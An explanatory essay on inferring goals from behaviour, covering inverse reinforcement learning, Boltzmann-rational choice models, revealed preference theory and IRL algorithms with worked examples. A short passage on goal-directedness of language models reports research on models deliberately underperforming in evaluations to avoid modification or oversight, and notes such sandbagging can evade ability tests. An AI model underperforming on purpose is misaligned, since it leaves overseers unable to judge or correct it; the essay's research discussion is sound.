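# Inferring values from behaviour: what choices reveal, what they leave open, and why capable agents can be harder to read

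## Goals, choices and decision rules: the background

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Economists do this with consumers. AI researchers took it up so that machines could learn what people want, and they now use the same methods to study the machines. A lost game of chess shows why this is difficult. An observer who has seen every move may still not know what the loser wanted, because the same moves could come from a player who wanted to win and played badly, one who lost on purpose, as a parent might against a small child, or one who did not care about the result and was only passing the time.

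*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses the lost game as a warning about machines. A machine that saw the losing move and assumed the player was perfectly rational might well conclude that the player preferred to lose. That conclusion follows logically from the assumption of perfect rationality, which is false.

The player's *policy* specifies what the player does in every situation, including positions that never came up in this game. The *reward function* represents the player's goals by assigning a number to how much the player wants each outcome or step. The *decision rule* is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including mistakes and biases. The *behavioural model* is the observer's assumption about that decision rule. Russell's machine used perfect rationality as its behavioural model, but the player's actual decision rule was that of a person who overlooks things.

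In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the decision rule a "planner" and write p(R) = π, where the planner p takes the reward function R and returns the policy π. In an interview with Filan (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah described the same object as a "planning module" that takes in the environment and the reward function and returns a policy. Overconfidence, for instance, is part of the module and not the reward function, because an overconfident player wants to win but picks moves that are unlikely to work.

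The observer sees some or all of the policy π and wants to infer the reward R, but has to assume a decision rule p to do so. If the player wanted to win but played badly, R rewards winning and p is faulty. If the player wanted to lose and played well, R is the opposite reward and p is a good decision rule. If the player did not care, R is zero everywhere and p is a habit that produces these moves regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann construct such pairs for any policy, and prove that an observer cannot identify the right one from observation alone.

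### Markov decision processes

To calculate anything, an observer needs a description of the player's situation. Economists and AI researchers mostly use the same one, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show in a survey of the two fields. It is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes one choice after another in a world partly down to chance. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the agent got there. The parts are:

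- States, s: the situations the agent can be in. In chess, a position with the player to move.
- Actions, a: what the agent can do in a state. Here, the legal moves.
- Transitions, P(s′ | s, a): the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The player does not control the opponent's reply, so the next position is uncertain.
- Reward, r(s, a): the payoff for taking action a in state s. Ordinary chess pays 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.
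- Discounting, γ, a number between 0 and 1: a reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its face value.
- Policy, π(a | s): the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.
- Value of a policy, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]: the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π.

A single action has a value too, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it is likely to lead. (Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor and use "decision rule" as another name for the policy. Most AI papers keep β for something else, which comes up below.)

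Even the discount factor affects what we can infer from the lost game. If losing has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99 per move, a loss on move 10 is worth about 0.90 and a loss on move 40 about 0.67, so a player who wanted to lose and chose optimally would resign at once. If γ is 1, a loss is worth the same whenever it comes, so forty sound moves followed by a blunder fit the wish to lose as well as an immediate resignation does.

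Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error, starts with a known reward and searches for a good policy. In the inference problem, the observer knows the environment, its rules and the agent's actions, but not the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is the family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour and a model of how the agent chooses.

### The Boltzmann-rational rule

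A perfect decision rule takes the action with the highest Q every time. As a behavioural model this is brittle. It gives an inferior move a probability of zero for anyone who wants to win, so one blunder rules that wish out for good, however well the player did before it. The usual repair is to let the agent make mistakes but to make the costly ones rarer:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

A *Boltzmann-rational* agent, named after a formula in statistical physics, chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value. The number β sets how strongly value influences choice. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity it approaches always choosing the action with the highest value. The odds of choosing a over b are exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b))), so only differences between values matter. Doubling every value and halving β leaves behaviour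 unchanged, so β has no meaning until someone fixes a scale for the rewards.

Some invented numbers show the rule at work as a behavioural model. Suppose a position offers a best move worth 0.6 to a player who wants to win, a decent move worth 0.5 and a blunder worth −0.8. To keep the sums simple, reverse the signs for a player who wants to lose, and make all the moves worth 0 to a player who does not care. The rule then gives these probabilities:

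| The player | Best move, β = 1 | Blunder, β = 1 | Best move, β = 5 | Blunder, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants to win | 46% | 11% | 62% | 0.06% |
| wants to lose | 16% | 66% | 0.09% | 99.8% |
| does not care | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

An observer who sees only the blunder should favour "wanted to lose" over "wanted to win" by a factor of about 6 if β is 1 and about 1,760 if β is 5. The move is the same in both cases, but the observer assumes a more careful player when β is 5.

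But the blunder comes at the end of a game. If the earlier positions were like this one and the player found the best move in them, two such moves are enough, at either value of β, to once again make winning a more probable goal than losing. It takes more good moves to make winning more probable than indifference, four at β = 1 and eleven at β = 5, because a blunder is unsurprising from someone who moves at random. Most games contain that many, so this observer reaches roughly the same conclusion as a human onlooker would. That depends on the slips being random and on the observer having only these explanations to choose between.

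Rawat and Rust describe two derivations of the Boltzmann formula, which explain the randomness differently. In the economists' derivation, the agent always takes the best action, but part of its reward is hidden from the observer. If that hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices look Boltzmann-random from outside. The AI derivation adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's own reward. A low β can therefore mean either that the agent is careless or that the observer cannot see what the agent sees, and the formula does not distinguish the two.

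*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the Boltzmann rule from axioms. If the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values, and better actions are likelier, then the odds must grow exponentially with the gap. This is because the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, while the gaps add, and exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products. The weak point is the assumption that the odds depend only on the gap, which means that other available actions don't affect them. That looks wrong when some actions are near-duplicates. If one chess plan is listed as two almost identical moves, the rule roughly doubles the plan's weight. Pitis also proposes the axioms as a guide to how artificial agents should choose, so they are not evidence about how people do choose.

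The case for applying the Boltzmann rule to human behaviour is more pragmatic. In the Filan interview, Shah argues that a behavioural model has to give every action a decent probability and rank better actions as likelier, and that the Boltzmann rule is a reasonable way to do both. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people often depart from the best choice in systematic ways, which noise does not capture. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the rule as the standard model of human decisions, usually with one fixed β for all the feedback. It proposes lowering β where bias is likely to distort people's judgement.

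### Why infer values at all

Chess is an easy case for a machine builder because the rules of the game already supply the reward. For most tasks, nobody has written one down. Rawat and Rust borrow the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear what number a half-wiped table should get. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, trace the difficulty partly to users, who often have only an implicit understanding of what they want done. Small errors in a written objective can also matter a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a learning agent scored highly by crashing round in circles and never finished the course. Because of experiences like this, researchers "no longer just define objectives and hope for the best", as the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification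 for Alignment* puts it, but try to learn them.

For some purposes, a machine can simply copy what people do, without any theory of what they want. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a driver who turns right at a particular intersection. A system that clones the behaviour learns to turn right there, while one that infers the reward tries to learn what made the route good, which is still useful when the road is closed.

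Copying people can also at best match human performance, as *What is ambitious value learning?* points out. A program that perfectly copied the chess loser would copy the blunder too, whereas programs trained by self-play on the known reward have surpassed the best human players. An inferred reward function might allow the same in other areas, but only if it leaves out the person's mistakes. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, therefore wants this research to pay particular attention to modelling mistakes. A machine that takes the blunder for something the person wanted will pursue it, and a more capable machine will do so more effectively.

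How much a machine must learn about a person's values depends on its job. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the machine learns what a person wants over the very long term, well enough to keep acting on those wishes if the person died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns what the user is trying to do in a particular task, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. For the chess player, the narrow question is whether they want to win this game. The ambitious question includes how much chess matters to them compared with their work and their children, and what they would want in circumstances nobody has yet encountered.

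Truly novel situations are probably the hardest case. *What is narrow value learning?* observes that people have not yet developed the criteria by which they would judge such situations, so there may be nothing to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would confine reward learning to narrow tasks, and to settings where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* raises the worry that narrow learning may not be enough. A capable machine could make much better long-term plans than any person, and knowing what someone wants on a given day does not tell it which of those plans they would welcome. The paper partly answers this worry by noting that staying in effective control of one's AI systems is itself a fairly clear goal, which a machine might learn without a complete theory of human values.

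### Machines reading people, people reading machines

So far this section has described a machine watching a person. Behaviour is meant broadly here, and Russell counts inaction, requests, commands and even social structures as evidence of what people want. People can also watch an AI system and try to infer its goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) relates its own work on AI agents to inverse reinforcement learning for this reason, and *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) adds that people's everyday guesses about each other's intentions are a form of the same inference. In each case, the observer sees only the policy that an unknown reward function and an unknown decision rule produce together.

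Almost the same chess puzzle arises when the player is a program. A commenter under the post *humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* asks whether a chess program that holds on to its bishops aims to keep them, or aims to win but was badly programmed and overrates them.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, put a similar question about language models, the systems behind chatbots. When a model does badly at a task, was it unable to do better, or did it not fully use the abilities it has? Their measure compares three levels of performance:

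goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A weak model that makes full use of its abilities can therefore score 1 and still fail the task. To estimate the "full use" term, Everitt and colleagues test the abilities separately, on subtasks such as measuring a block, and work out how well a model with those abilities could do on the full task of building a tower. The goal comes from the task, so the score measures how far a model applies its abilities to that goal, not what else it might be pursuing.

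*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work on models that underperform in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. It also argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable, because behaving well can serve other aims too. Testing abilities separately does not by itself reveal deliberate underperformance, because a system that also held back on the subtasks would merely look weak.

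## What choices show in the economics of revealed preference

Economists took up the same inference problem in the 1930s, with shoppers in place of chess players. They explained purchases by *utility*, a number for how much a person wants each bundle of goods, which plays the same role as the reward function in AI. But nobody knew how to measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to remove "the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics and derive the laws of demand from restrictions on choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how the programme instead produced methods for constructing utility functions from lists of purchases. Economists now use them to predict choices they have not observed.

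### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose a buyer spends their whole budget on bundle x. If bundle y would have cost no more at the same prices, the buyer could have bought y instead, so the purchase reveals a preference for x over y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the buyer also passed up whatever the leftover money would have bought. In symbols, purchase t directly reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ when pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, where p·x means price times quantity, summed over the goods.

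Samuelson's condition, the *weak axiom*, is that a buyer who reveals a preference for x over a different bundle y never reveals one for y over x. The axiom compares only pairs, so a buyer can satisfy it while revealing preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of any length and showed that the extended version implies everything about demand that utility theory does. Economists now mostly use a version that also allows for ties, which Hal Varian named the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. Under GARP, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, then x must not have been strictly cheaper than y when the buyer bought y.

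Two shopping trips are enough to violate it. There are two goods, and (1, 2) means one unit of the first and two of the second.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Bundle passed over | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | (1, 2) | 4 |

On the first trip the buyer could have bought (2, 1) and had 1 left over, enough for another third of a unit of each good. If more of each good is better, the buyer must value the bundle they chose at least as much as that larger bundle, and so strictly more than (2, 1). The second trip gives the opposite ranking by the same argument, so no stable utility function that values more of each good fits both trips.

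We cannot tell from the purchases alone whether the buyer's tastes changed between the trips or the buyer made a mistake. If we drop the condition that more is better, any purchases could come from a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles, much as the chess player who did not care about the result could have made any move.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases fits some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences with a strict link. This is the theorem as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024). The "only if" part is easy to prove. Along a cycle, utility can never rise from one bundle to the next, and it falls at the strict link, so the first bundle would need to have less utility than itself.

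For the other direction, Afriat constructs the function. If there is no such cycle, one can find a utility level uₜ and a positive weight λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

The weight λₜ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer at purchase t. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all the purchases. If the buyer could have afforded x at purchase t, then x cost no more than xₜ, so the value for t is at most uₜ, and so is the utility of x. The inequalities guarantee that xₜ itself has utility uₜ, so each purchase was the best the buyer could afford.

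### What a consistent buyer has revealed

Suppose the buyer instead makes the opposite choices, taking (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1), with a budget of 4 each time. The other bundle would have cost 5 on both trips, which is over budget, so the purchases pass the test. But they don't show which bundle the buyer prefers. With both weights set to 1, Afriat's inequalities allow the two bundles to have equal utility, or either one to have half a point more. Utility is therefore only partly identifiable, even for a buyer who is assumed never to make a mistake.

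In *How Revealing Is Revealed Preference?*, Blundell (2005) responds to economists' long-standing complaint that data which pass the test yield no precise predictions. He argues that newer methods can put tight bounds on how demand will respond. More data helps when it includes budget lines that cross. If a buyer's income rises while relative prices stay the same, the lines never cross, and a buyer who spends the whole budget each time will pass the test whatever they buy.

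Even an unlimited record of purchases would not show how strongly a buyer prefers one bundle to another. If a utility function fits the data, so does its cube, or any other transformation that keeps the bundles in the same order, and the gaps in utility between them can become as large or small as one likes. Afriat's buyer never makes mistakes, so the purchases lack the information about these gaps that the Boltzmann rule gets from how often a person chooses a worse option.

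Consistency also doesn't show why people choose as they do, or whether their choices are good for them. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) points out that people who consistently sought their own pain and suffering could satisfy the axioms as well as anyone else. People also have preferences about things that don't affect their own interests, such as Hausman's example of a voter who wants the Republicans to win back the Senate while rightly believing that the result will make no difference to her.

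### How consistent people are

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a buyer fails it with even one small violation. Afriat also proposed a score for how bad the violations are. To compute it, we multiply every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and count a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles the buyer could have afforded with the reduced budget. The score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. The buyer in the table scores 0.8, because the rejected bundle cost 4 out of a budget of 5.

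Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this score in a general population. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands, and each made 25 choices online. In each round, participants divided a budget of points between two accounts, at new prices drawn by the computer. Only one account would then pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. At the end, participants received €0.25 for each point they had earned in one round, which the computer picked at random.

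The average score was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory experiment, even though facing 50 rounds made their test stricter. Within the Dutch sample, Choi and colleagues found that older participants scored 5.1 percentage points below younger ones, and low-income participants scored 3.3 points below high-income ones. The gaps by education and by sex were about half as large as the gap by age.

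These contradictions could be mistakes, or they could result from something the experimenters could not see, such as a taste that shifts from round to round. The best evidence that they are mistakes comes from outside the experiment. In the main analysis of 517 households, those in which the person who looked after the finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency had about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan barely changed the estimate. This is still a correlation, in a fairly small sample of people reporting their own wealth. But people who contradict themselves in a game about points also seem to do worse with money, as one would expect if many of the contradictions were errors.

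A perfect score is no proof of good choices, however. Someone who puts every point into the blue account, whatever the prices, scores 1, because these choices maximise the number of blue points. In many rounds this person pays more for points than they need to, since the red account has the same chance of paying out. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts and their prices swapped, and computed the score again. The average fell to 0.733. (The two shopping trips in the table are exactly such a pair. A participant who takes more of the dearer points contradicts their own mirror image.)

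The mirror test depends on the researchers' assumption that nobody has a reason to care which account pays. That assumption is hard to dispute, but it is a judgement about what people can sensibly want, and none of the 25 choices established it. A person can also score highly by following a simple rule of thumb to cope with a complicated task. Choi and colleagues note that the preferences such choices reveal may not be the person's true ones.

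### Norms, menus and beliefs

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that no test can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket might politely go without, but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest chooses nothing over an apple from the smaller menu and an apple over nothing from the larger one, which violates the weak axiom even though the guest's behaviour isn't confused.

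A menu can also change what the chooser believes. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. The customer may think that a kitchen that serves frog's legs can cook a good steak.

The usual solution is to describe the options more finely. The guest turned down "the last apple", which is a different option from "an apple", so the contradiction goes away. This seems right about the guest. But with fine enough descriptions, nobody ever faces the same option twice, so no two choices can conflict and everybody passes the consistency test. Somebody has to decide that being the last apple is a relevant difference and that being in the blue account is not. Sen's objection therefore still holds, though it matters less for grocery purchases, where the descriptions are rarely in dispute.

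On Hausman's account, a preference in economics ranks options by everything that matters to the chooser, including moral commitments but not beliefs or constraints. In that sense the guest did prefer to leave the apple. But a host who concluded that the guest doesn't like apples would be mistaken, because the choice reflected manners as well as appetite.

Hausman's main objection concerns beliefs. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. They make the same choice despite opposite preferences, so an observer who doesn't know what Tony believes will get his preference wrong. Inferring people's beliefs from their behaviour likewise requires assuming something about what they want. Even taking someone's word for what they believe means assuming that they want to tell the truth.

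Many choices also depend on preferences between outcomes the chooser cannot choose between. A voter picks a candidate because of a preference about who wins, which no single voter decides. In a game, a player's best move depends on how they rank outcomes that only the opponent can bring about. Hausman argued on similar grounds in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

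Johanna Thoma disagrees in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but she includes those beliefs in the description of the options. On her account, Tony, who thought Vesuvio was closed, chose from a menu with only Bella Napoli on it, so his choice revealed nothing about Vesuvio. A preference can then still be a pattern in what people choose or would choose. According to Beck, Thoma sees several advantages in leaving the mental causes of choice unspecified, among them that economists can stay out of disputes about psychology and that their theory applies however people make up their minds.

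Hausman replies that this gives up what made the approach attractive. If Tony and Vincent chose from different menus, nobody can see what they chose by watching them walk into the restaurant. And most preferences concern choices a person has never faced, so Thoma has to appeal to what they *would* choose if they believed they had the option. Hausman thinks such a disposition is just a mental preference. Beck adds that one can keep the black box without identifying preferences with choices, because a preference could be whatever inner state plays the right part in producing behaviour, regardless of what it consists of. Hausman grants that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in this broad sense.

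Critics also object that if a preference is only a pattern of choice, it cannot explain any choice, since "she chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" would mean that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by showing that many separate choices fit one pattern, without naming a cause.

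Much of this dispute does not matter for inferring values. Hausman treats Tony's false belief as part of his mental state, while Thoma treats it as part of how his options are described. Both need to know about the belief before they can say what Tony wants, and they cannot learn it just by watching him eat.

### Judging welfare when choices conflict

Governments often want to know which policy would leave people better off. The traditional method is to pick the one that gives people what they would choose for themselves, but this fails when they choose differently on different occasions. Two proposals from 2008 deal with this problem in nearly opposite ways.

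Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rely only on choices and draw fewer conclusions from them. Roughly, they count x as better than y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions this relation contains no cycles, so there is always at least one option that it ranks below no other. They also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what people chose. Where choices conflict, their criterion leaves the options unranked. The dinner guest took an apple on one occasion and went without on another, though both options were available each time, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. It does not rank the two bundles in the table either.

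In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim counts it as an advantage that the method needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. But it does assume that choice is the right standard of welfare. That assumption is least convincing when someone makes the same mistake every time. If a saver always misreads the fees and so always picks the worse of two pension plans, the criterion ranks the worse plan higher. Bernheim and Rangel leave room for refinements, and an analyst could exclude choices that rest on a misunderstanding, but the analyst would then have to decide which choices those are.

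Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, try to infer people's mistakes from behaviour as well, using how they bet. Suppose someone watches a fair coin come up heads six times, and we vary the odds until they switch from betting on tails to betting on heads. If the switching point shows that they put the chance of tails at 55%, they will choose a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.48 if the next flip is tails over one that pays $1 with probability 0.52 if it is heads. Their real chance of winning is then 24%, when it could have been 26%. After six tails they make the opposite error, and when they have seen no flips they make none.

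Köszegi and Rabin find it far more plausible that this person believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a tail is due after a run of heads, than that they enjoy betting on change. Identifying the error lets us interpret their other choices. Suppose that after six heads the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and wants the reverse after six tails. Given the fallacy, they are attaching blueberries to the outcome they think is more likely, so they like blueberries better. We could not infer a preference between the berries if they merely enjoyed betting on change.

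The outside assumption is that a dollar is worth the same to the person however the coin lands. This is surely true for coins, but Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge that it fails when people already have a stake in the event. An investor who owns shares will be poorer if the market falls, so they may bet on a fall even without expecting one, because that is when the money would be most useful.

They also argue that the traditional method needs such assumptions too. If someone always picks cake over a painful death, their choices are still consistent with their being happiest when a painful death is imposed on them without any choice. Nobody believes this, but no choice could refute it, because it concerns an outcome the person doesn't choose. Ruling it out requires assuming that people rank outcomes the same way whether or not they choose them. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also depends on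 that assumption when a planner uses it to decide for someone else.

Köszegi and Rabin face a harder problem when two theories of error fit the same behaviour. They describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would choose that now, but asks for them during labour. Perhaps she could not imagine beforehand how bad the pain would be, and her later choice is the one to respect. Or perhaps she lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, and it would have been better to hold her to the earlier choice. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks neither option above the other. Köszegi and Rabin's answer depends on the theory of error, so they suggest looking for further predictions on which the theories differ. They also give a possible model for such a test. If people's bets on what they will order at a later meal depend on their hunger when they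 bet, but their orders depend on their hunger when they order, a failure of imagination explains the pattern and poor self-control does not.

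## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function, and why many fit

Afriat's buyer chooses each bundle for its own sake, but much of what people do is for the sake of what follows. Someone who walks to the station in the rain probably doesn't enjoy the walk, so an observer has to consider where it leads in order to explain it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) deals with such sequences of actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem, which is older than the name, to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could work out the costs that an optimal controller minimises by watching it.

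A small example shows how the methods work. Each morning a person stands on a corner between a tea shop and a coffee shop, goes into one of them and stays there. There are three states, the corner and the two shops, and the only choice that matters is which shop to enter. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

### The main algorithms

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms under the name in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The simplest takes the environment and the agent's complete policy as inputs, and assumes that the policy is optimal. If so, the action the agent takes in each state must be worth at least as much as any alternative. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition like this, for every action a:

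(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy and under action a. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The whole expression therefore compares the value of the states the observed action leads to with the value of those a leads to.

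Like Afriat's conditions, these are linear inequalities in the unknown numbers, and they usually have many solutions. R = 0, the reward of the chess player who did not care, is always one of them. Ng and Russell therefore need a rule for picking one reward. In Amin and Singh's version, the rule picks the reward that maximises the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty λ on the size of the rewards. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

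Suppose the person on the corner always goes for tea. The inequalities then require only that the tea shop's reward is at least as high as the coffee shop's. Because the person stays for good, the margin is ten times the difference between the two rewards. The programme gives the tea shop the highest reward allowed and the coffee shop the lowest if λ is below 10, but sets every reward to zero if λ is above 10. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so anything the programme returns beyond "tea is at least as good as coffee" comes from λ.

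Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by no longer insisting on the right reward. Their example is driving, where people trade off speed, distance from other cars, a preference for the middle lane and so on, without being able to say how much weight each gets. The designer lists such features, and the method assumes that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights w. A policy's *feature expectations*, μ, are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average. The value of the policy is then w·μ. The algorithm takes the expert's feature expectations, estimated from recorded drives, and goes round a loop:

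1. Start with any policy and compute its μ.
2. Find the weights that put the expert ahead of every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen ε.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The loop outputs a set of policies that can be mixed to get feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The mixture's value is then also close to the expert's, whatever the true weights are, as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But they guarantee only that the learner does about as well as the expert, and they note that the weights from the last round may differ from the expert's.

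Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each reward function that might be right. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it on the observed choices, using the Boltzmann rule to calculate how likely each choice would be under that reward function. The method allows for an agent that makes mistakes, and it doesn't require observing the agent in every state.

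Two candidate rewards could describe the person on the corner. Tea is better than coffee by 1 under the first, and coffee is better than tea by 1 under the second. Both are equally likely at first, and β is 1. A tea lover chooses tea with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and a coffee lover chooses it with probability 27%. Each choice of tea therefore multiplies the odds that the person is a tea lover by e, about 2.7. After three teas in a row the odds are e³, about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. A coffee on the fourth morning would lower the odds to about 7 to 1.

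The answer depends on which candidates we include. If we add someone who prefers tea by 2, three teas favour this candidate over the milder tea lover by a factor of about 1.7, and someone who prefers tea by 10 fits even better. As long as the person drinks only tea, stronger preferences always fit better, and only the prior limits the estimate. If the person sometimes chooses coffee, the data limit it too.

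Ramachandran and Amir suggest priors for different situations, such as one that favours rewards near zero when most states probably don't matter, and one that favours extreme rewards when a few states are goals. They also prove that, when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method gives the most probable reward under a prior of the first type. The penalty λ therefore acts as a prior, and the Bayesian version has the advantage of making that prior explicit and reporting the uncertainty that remains.

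Real problems have too many candidate reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples them. It proposes small random steps from one reward function to a neighbouring one, and accepts or rejects each step according to their relative probability. The rewards it passes through form a sample from the updated distribution. A machine can then average these rewards and follow the best policy for the average, which Ramachandran and Amir prove is the best it can do under that uncertainty. In tests on random environments with up to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's, though the agents were simulated and behaved almost optimally.

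Ziebart, Maas and colleagues returned to feature matching in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Feature matching is also ambiguous, because many mixtures of routes can add up to the same feature totals. They choose the mixture that matches the totals and is otherwise as random as possible, so it contains no preferences that the totals don't require. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is then proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the path's feature totals and θ the weights. To fit θ, the algorithm computes the totals the current weights would produce, raises the weight of any feature the real drivers have more of, lowers the weight of any they have less of, and repeats until the totals match.

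The randomness now applies to whole paths, whereas Ramachandran and Amir apply it to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination. One turning leads to the first route, and the other to a fork between the remaining two. A driver who is Boltzmann-rational at each junction takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, while the path-based model gives each route a probability of one third. That seems fairer here, but the model also predicts more traffic through an area with many nearly identical side streets, which is the Boltzmann rule's problem with near-duplicates again.

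Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips kept back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The learned feature weights are therefore useful for predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh, but the result is weak evidence that they are the drivers' own, because any other weights that produce the same routes would have scored the same.

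Most current algorithms still assume that the agent is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or a maximiser of *causal entropy*, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The last model adapts Ziebart's idea to worlds with chance in them. Its agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. This agent allows for its own future mistakes, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would act perfectly from then on. The causal-entropy agent might therefore take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because it could miss a connection.

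The computation has changed more. PolicyWalk is slow because it has to keep working out which behaviour would be optimal as the reward changes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, which instead searches through the values of actions and computes the reward from them. This takes much less computation, because an action's reward is its value minus the discounted value of where it leads. The paper compares ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with AVRIL, a 2021 method that trains neural networks to approximate the distribution over rewards.

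### What stays open when the decision rule is known

Many reward functions would fit an agent's behaviour even if the observer had all the information these algorithms could use: the full policy, the environment, the discount factor and the agent's exact decision rule. With people, nobody knows the decision rule, which adds further ambiguity.

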